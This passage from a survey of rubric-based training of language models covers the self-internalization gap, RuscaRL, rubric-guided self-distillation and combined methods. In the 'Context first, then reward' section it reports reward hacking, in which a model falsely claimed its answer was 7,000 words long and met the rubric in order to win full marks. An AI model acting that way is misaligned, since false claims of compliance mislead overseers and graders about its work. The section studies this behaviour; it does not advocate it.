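Stopping training at the peak would avoid much of the damage, but the training reward keeps rising past that point, so it can't be used to find it. A panel of strong judges can find the peak, but each check takes three calls to leading models for every criterion of every test prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that avoids these calls, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

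At each check, the researchers show the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average of [log P(response | prompt) − log P(response | prompt and rubric)]

Both logarithms are averaged per token, so long responses don't dominate. If a response averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, its gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without seeing the rubric as it would if it saw it.

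In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier in medicine, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its own peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward.

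The signal helped only a little in those runs because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak. It would help more in a run like Yang and colleagues' science experiment, where the score fell by more than 20 points, but they did not measure the gap. The gap also cannot show what a rubric leaves out, since it measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric. Under the strong verifier in medicine, the gap was still closing near the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

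## 2024 to 2026: letting the model read the rubric while it answers

The model writing the answer can also read the rubric, either before it starts or while it revises a draft. Researchers have used this to improve individual answers and to train models to write as if they had read a rubric when they aren't given one.

### Draft, check and revise

Chen and colleagues class TICK, a 2024 checklist method, with methods that extract checkable constraints from an instruction and judge each one as met or not met. A model can use such a checklist to correct itself without further training. It writes a draft, answers each checklist question about it, revises whatever failed, and checks again.

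Suppose the draft is kettle notice D, which apologizes well but has four bullet points. The model answers no to "Are there exactly three bullet points?" and merges two of the bullets. It then has to go through all the questions again, because the new wording may have pushed the notice past 120 words.

The loop fixes only the faults that the check finds. A checklist taken from the request misses any requirement the request doesn't state, such as a shop's rule that customers don't need a receipt.

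### How much a full rubric helps

A grader's rubric often includes such unstated requirements. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better models answer when they can read the rubric. It used 4,000 training prompts per subject from RubricHub, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the responses.

| Model | Medicine | Medicine, rubric in view | Science | Science, rubric in view |
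|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0% | 71.0% | 31.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0% | 78.0% | 38.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 43.6% | 89.8% | 47.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 48.4% | 91.6% | 51.5% | 83.6% |

The gain is 31 to 46 points, but the models had access to the rubric that the judge used to grade them. The result shows that these models could meet most of the criteria when given the rubric. Users rarely supply one, so the harder problem is to get similar responses without it.

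### Showing criteria early and withdrawing them

GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, so if the policy almost never apologizes, training has few apologies to reward. To address this, *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RuscaRL (rubric-scaffolded reinforcement learning), which puts some of the criteria in the prompt early in training and removes them later.

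In a group of G responses, the policy sees this share of the criteria when it writes response i:

share = (G − i)/(G − 1) × 1/(1 + exp(α(t − t₀)))

The first factor gives the first response the whole rubric and the last response none of it, so that the group stays varied. The second factor shrinks as training proceeds. Here t is the fraction of training completed, t₀ is the point at which the factor reaches one half, and α controls how suddenly it falls. For most models α is 125 and t₀ is 0.2. With the four kettle criteria and a group of four, rounding to whole criteria gives:

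| Training completed | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 criteria | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% and later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge, Qwen3-32B, grades every response on the full rubric, whichever criteria the policy saw. The reward is the points earned divided by the sum of all positive points. Some criteria carry negative points, so a bad response can score below zero.

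When RuscaRL updates the policy, it computes the probability of each response given the request alone, without the criteria. Good responses that the policy wrote with the criteria in the prompt therefore become more probable without them. In theory, the update should also correct for the criteria's influence by dividing by the response's probability when they are in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this, but the correction varies widely between responses, and the HealthBench score was 44.8% with it, compared with 56.4% without it.

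They compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with separate training data for medicine and for instruction following:

| Training | HealthBench, 500 prompts | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 71.0% | 26.8% |
| Rubric as reward only | 52.0% | 75.1% | 29.3% |
| The same, all criteria in the prompt throughout | 36.8% | 71.9% | 28.6% |
| RuscaRL | 56.4% | 75.3% | 31.0% |
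| SFT on GPT-4.1's responses, then rubric as reward | 55.5% | 82.1% | 29.6% |
| The same SFT, then RuscaRL | 56.9% | 82.5% | 30.6% |

Keeping the criteria in the prompt throughout training did worse than never showing them, presumably because the policy came to depend on a list it didn't have at test time. Withdrawing the criteria added 4.4 points on HealthBench but only 0.2 on IFEval, where the request already states the constraints, so repeating them helps little. After SFT on a stronger model's responses, RuscaRL added only 1.4 points on HealthBench, so SFT had already provided most of the same benefit.

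Zhou and colleagues also argue that the method teaches the policy to write responses it was very unlikely to write before. On the test prompts, 321 responses were more than twice as probable per token as under the original model, compared with 45 after training with the reward alone. These counts don't measure quality, and the response with the second-largest increase in probability scored no better than the original model's. In another test, RuscaRL's best response out of 2,048 scored higher than the best from either the original model or the policy trained with the reward alone. However, Qwen3-32B graded that test too, and choosing the highest of 2,048 scores favors responses that it overrates.

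### Training on the model's own better-informed predictions

RuscaRL still needs a judge. Rezaei and colleagues removed the judge from training and used the gap in their first table as the training signal. This idea is close to the self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues use to decide when to stop training.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation both start as the same model, and the teacher never changes. Each step has three parts:

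1. The student reads the request and writes one response.
2. The teacher reads the request, the rubric and the student's response. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher writes nothing of its own. For a response of T tokens, training minimizes

loss = (1/T) Σ D(Sₜ, Qₜ)

where Sₜ is the student's distribution over the next token at position t, and Qₜ is the teacher's. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

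D(S, Q) = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(S + Q)

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The researchers also clip large values.

Suppose the student has written "Customers who" and is about to continue with "ignore these rules will lose their refund", as in notice B. These invented probabilities show what the teacher adds after reading the criterion against threats:

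| Next word | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| bought | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| any other word | 0.50 | 0.40 |

D is about 0.12 here before clipping, so training makes "ignore" less probable and "bought" more probable. At a position where the rubric makes no difference, the two distributions match and D is zero.

For reasoning models, the researchers compute the loss only on the final answer, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points. The teacher's instructions tell it not to refer to the criteria, but its reasoning did so in 70% to 73% of medical examples, often by number. A student trained on that reasoning would learn to cite criteria it can't see.

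### Quality and cost against a judge's reward

Rezaei and colleagues trained the same four models with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-5.4 graded the results on 300 prompts per test. The table shows the results for the two larger models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | After GRPO | After self-distillation | Qwen3-8B | After GRPO | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medicine | 25.1% | 35.5% | 37.0% | 39.2% | 43.2% | 47.1% |
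| HealthBench | 23.5% | 32.9% | 30.1% | 39.6% | 41.4% | 42.2% |
| RubricHub, science | 32.4% | 36.3% | 35.9% | 46.0% | 47.7% | 50.3% |
| ResearchQA | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 72.7% |

Across all four models, self-distillation gained 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most results come from single runs, and the researchers call the two methods equal in quality.

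The amount of sampling and grading differs much more. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt in each of five passes through the data, and the judge graded them all. That took about 1.0 million judge calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science. Self-distillation sampled one response per prompt in each pass and made no judge calls.

The equality depends on the judge. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO nearly matched self-distillation on RubricHub's medical prompts (36.7% against 36.8%) and scored higher on the scientific ones (39.2% against 35.9%). The researchers recommend self-distillation when a good judge is too expensive or unavailable, and when the model improves a lot when given the rubric.

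Even then, the student recovered only about 20% of the gap in medicine and 11% in science. These shares are rough, because a different judge measured the gap on different prompts. A low share isn't surprising, because a student can learn from training that medical answers usually need a warning, but it can't learn an unstated fact about one shop's receipts that way.

### One response by both routes

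Notice B, which meets three of the four kettle criteria, shows how the two uses of a rubric differ.

Using the rubric as a reward reduces the judge's four verdicts on B to a single score of 0.75. The first group of four notices also averaged 0.75, so B gives GRPO no direct training signal, even though the judge found that it threatens the customer.

The teacher receives the rubric as context and supplies a target for every token of B. The target changes sharply near the threat and hardly at all around "30 June". B doesn't have to be compared with other notices.

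| | Rubric as reward | Rubric as context |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from B | one number, compared with the group | a probability distribution at every token |
| Locates the threat | no | yes, if the teacher's predictions change there |
| Checks the finished notice | yes | no |
| Main source of error | the judge's verdicts | the teacher's predictions |

More signal isn't necessarily better, because a program can count the 130 words in a finished notice, whereas a teacher that predicts one token at a time may not detect that the notice has run past its limit. The student also learns to imitate the teacher rather than to satisfy the rubric, so training with a reward can in principle improve it further. The comparison included no test of explicit constraints, such as IFEval, so it is uncertain how well self-distillation would teach a word limit.

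### Context first, then reward

Two papers from October 2026 combine the routes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the teacher with the rubric, then trained the student with GRPO on the rubric reward. GPT-4o-mini graded the final responses and had to quote supporting text before giving credit for content. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, out of 1:

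| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| Context only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| SFT on the teacher's responses, then reward | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
| Context, then reward | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

The first stage also affected how much the model later hacked its reward. In a science run that began with SFT, the model described a derivation without giving it, claimed that its answer had at least 7,000 words and met the rubric criteria, and received full marks from the training judge. By step 600, a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% in the run that began with the context stage. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses and was told to ignore claims of compliance, the SFT run's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the other run's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang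 and colleagues suggest that the student learned to make these claims from the SFT examples, because the teacher that wrote them was prompted to maximize its rubric score.

In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of training at once, with a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. Self-distillation alone scored 2.0 to 5.1 points below GRPO on all four tests in the training subjects. Their training judge, Qwen3.8-27B, is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, which may explain why they didn't find the two methods equal when Rezaei and colleagues did.

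RELAY uses the teacher partly where the reward provides no signal, such as when all responses in a group get the same reward. This happened in 10.9% of groups with the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter policy. RELAY applies the teacher to low-scoring responses whose advantage is about zero and to responses that scored above their group's average. When the student stops getting much closer to the teacher, which happened between steps 122 and 171 of 400, RELAY removes the teacher and continues with GRPO. This combination beat GRPO alone by 1.4 to 6.0 points.

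### When the rubric is wrong

Shan and Shao note that methods with a rubric for each prompt depend on both the rubric writer and the evaluator. Self-distillation removes only the dependence on the evaluator. If the rubric mistakenly gives the refund deadline as 30 July, a judge rewards notices that say July, and a teacher that follows the rubric also makes "July" more probable.

Zhou and colleagues damaged their medical rubrics in five ways and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version. The untrained model scored 23.4% on HealthBench.

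| Rubric in training | Reward only | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7% | 49.8% |
| Conflicting criteria added | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2% | 48.1% |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4% | 11.9% |
| Rewards and penalties reversed | 4.3% | 8.2% |

RuscaRL mostly kept the lead it already had over the reward-only method when the rubrics were flawed, although the paper calls it more robust. Removing half the criteria lowered RuscaRL's score by 8.3 points and the reward-only method's by 8.8, and conflicting criteria hurt RuscaRL more. Training with an incomplete rubric was still far better than no training, but a rubric that rewarded the wrong behavior made the model much worse.

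Surprisingly, self-distillation worked almost as well when the teacher read the wrong rubric. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on science questions and altered the rubrics that the teacher read. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9 on six tests before training and 70.6 after training with the intended rubrics. It still reached 70.2 with half the criteria removed and 70.0 with a rubric from a different question.

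Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher corrected bad criteria with the help of a reference answer, but they describe the teacher at this stage as reading only the question and the rubric. Most of the gain may instead have had little to do with the rubric's content. Any list of criteria might prompt the teacher to answer more carefully, and the student could learn that habit even from an irrelevant list. In that case, the quality of the rubric would matter little. Rezaei and colleagues didn't try mismatched rubrics, so their gains could have the same explanation.

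Leaving a criterion out of the rubric may do less harm when a teacher model reads the rubric as context than when the rubric determines a reward. A policy trained on a reward can sacrifice any quality the rubric omits if doing so raises its score, but the teacher still answers as it normally would on anything the rubric doesn't cover. In an audit of Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench responses, GPT-5.4 counted about 5 false medical claims per response before training, 17 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation. These counts are approximate because GPT-5.4 judged the claims from its own knowledge.
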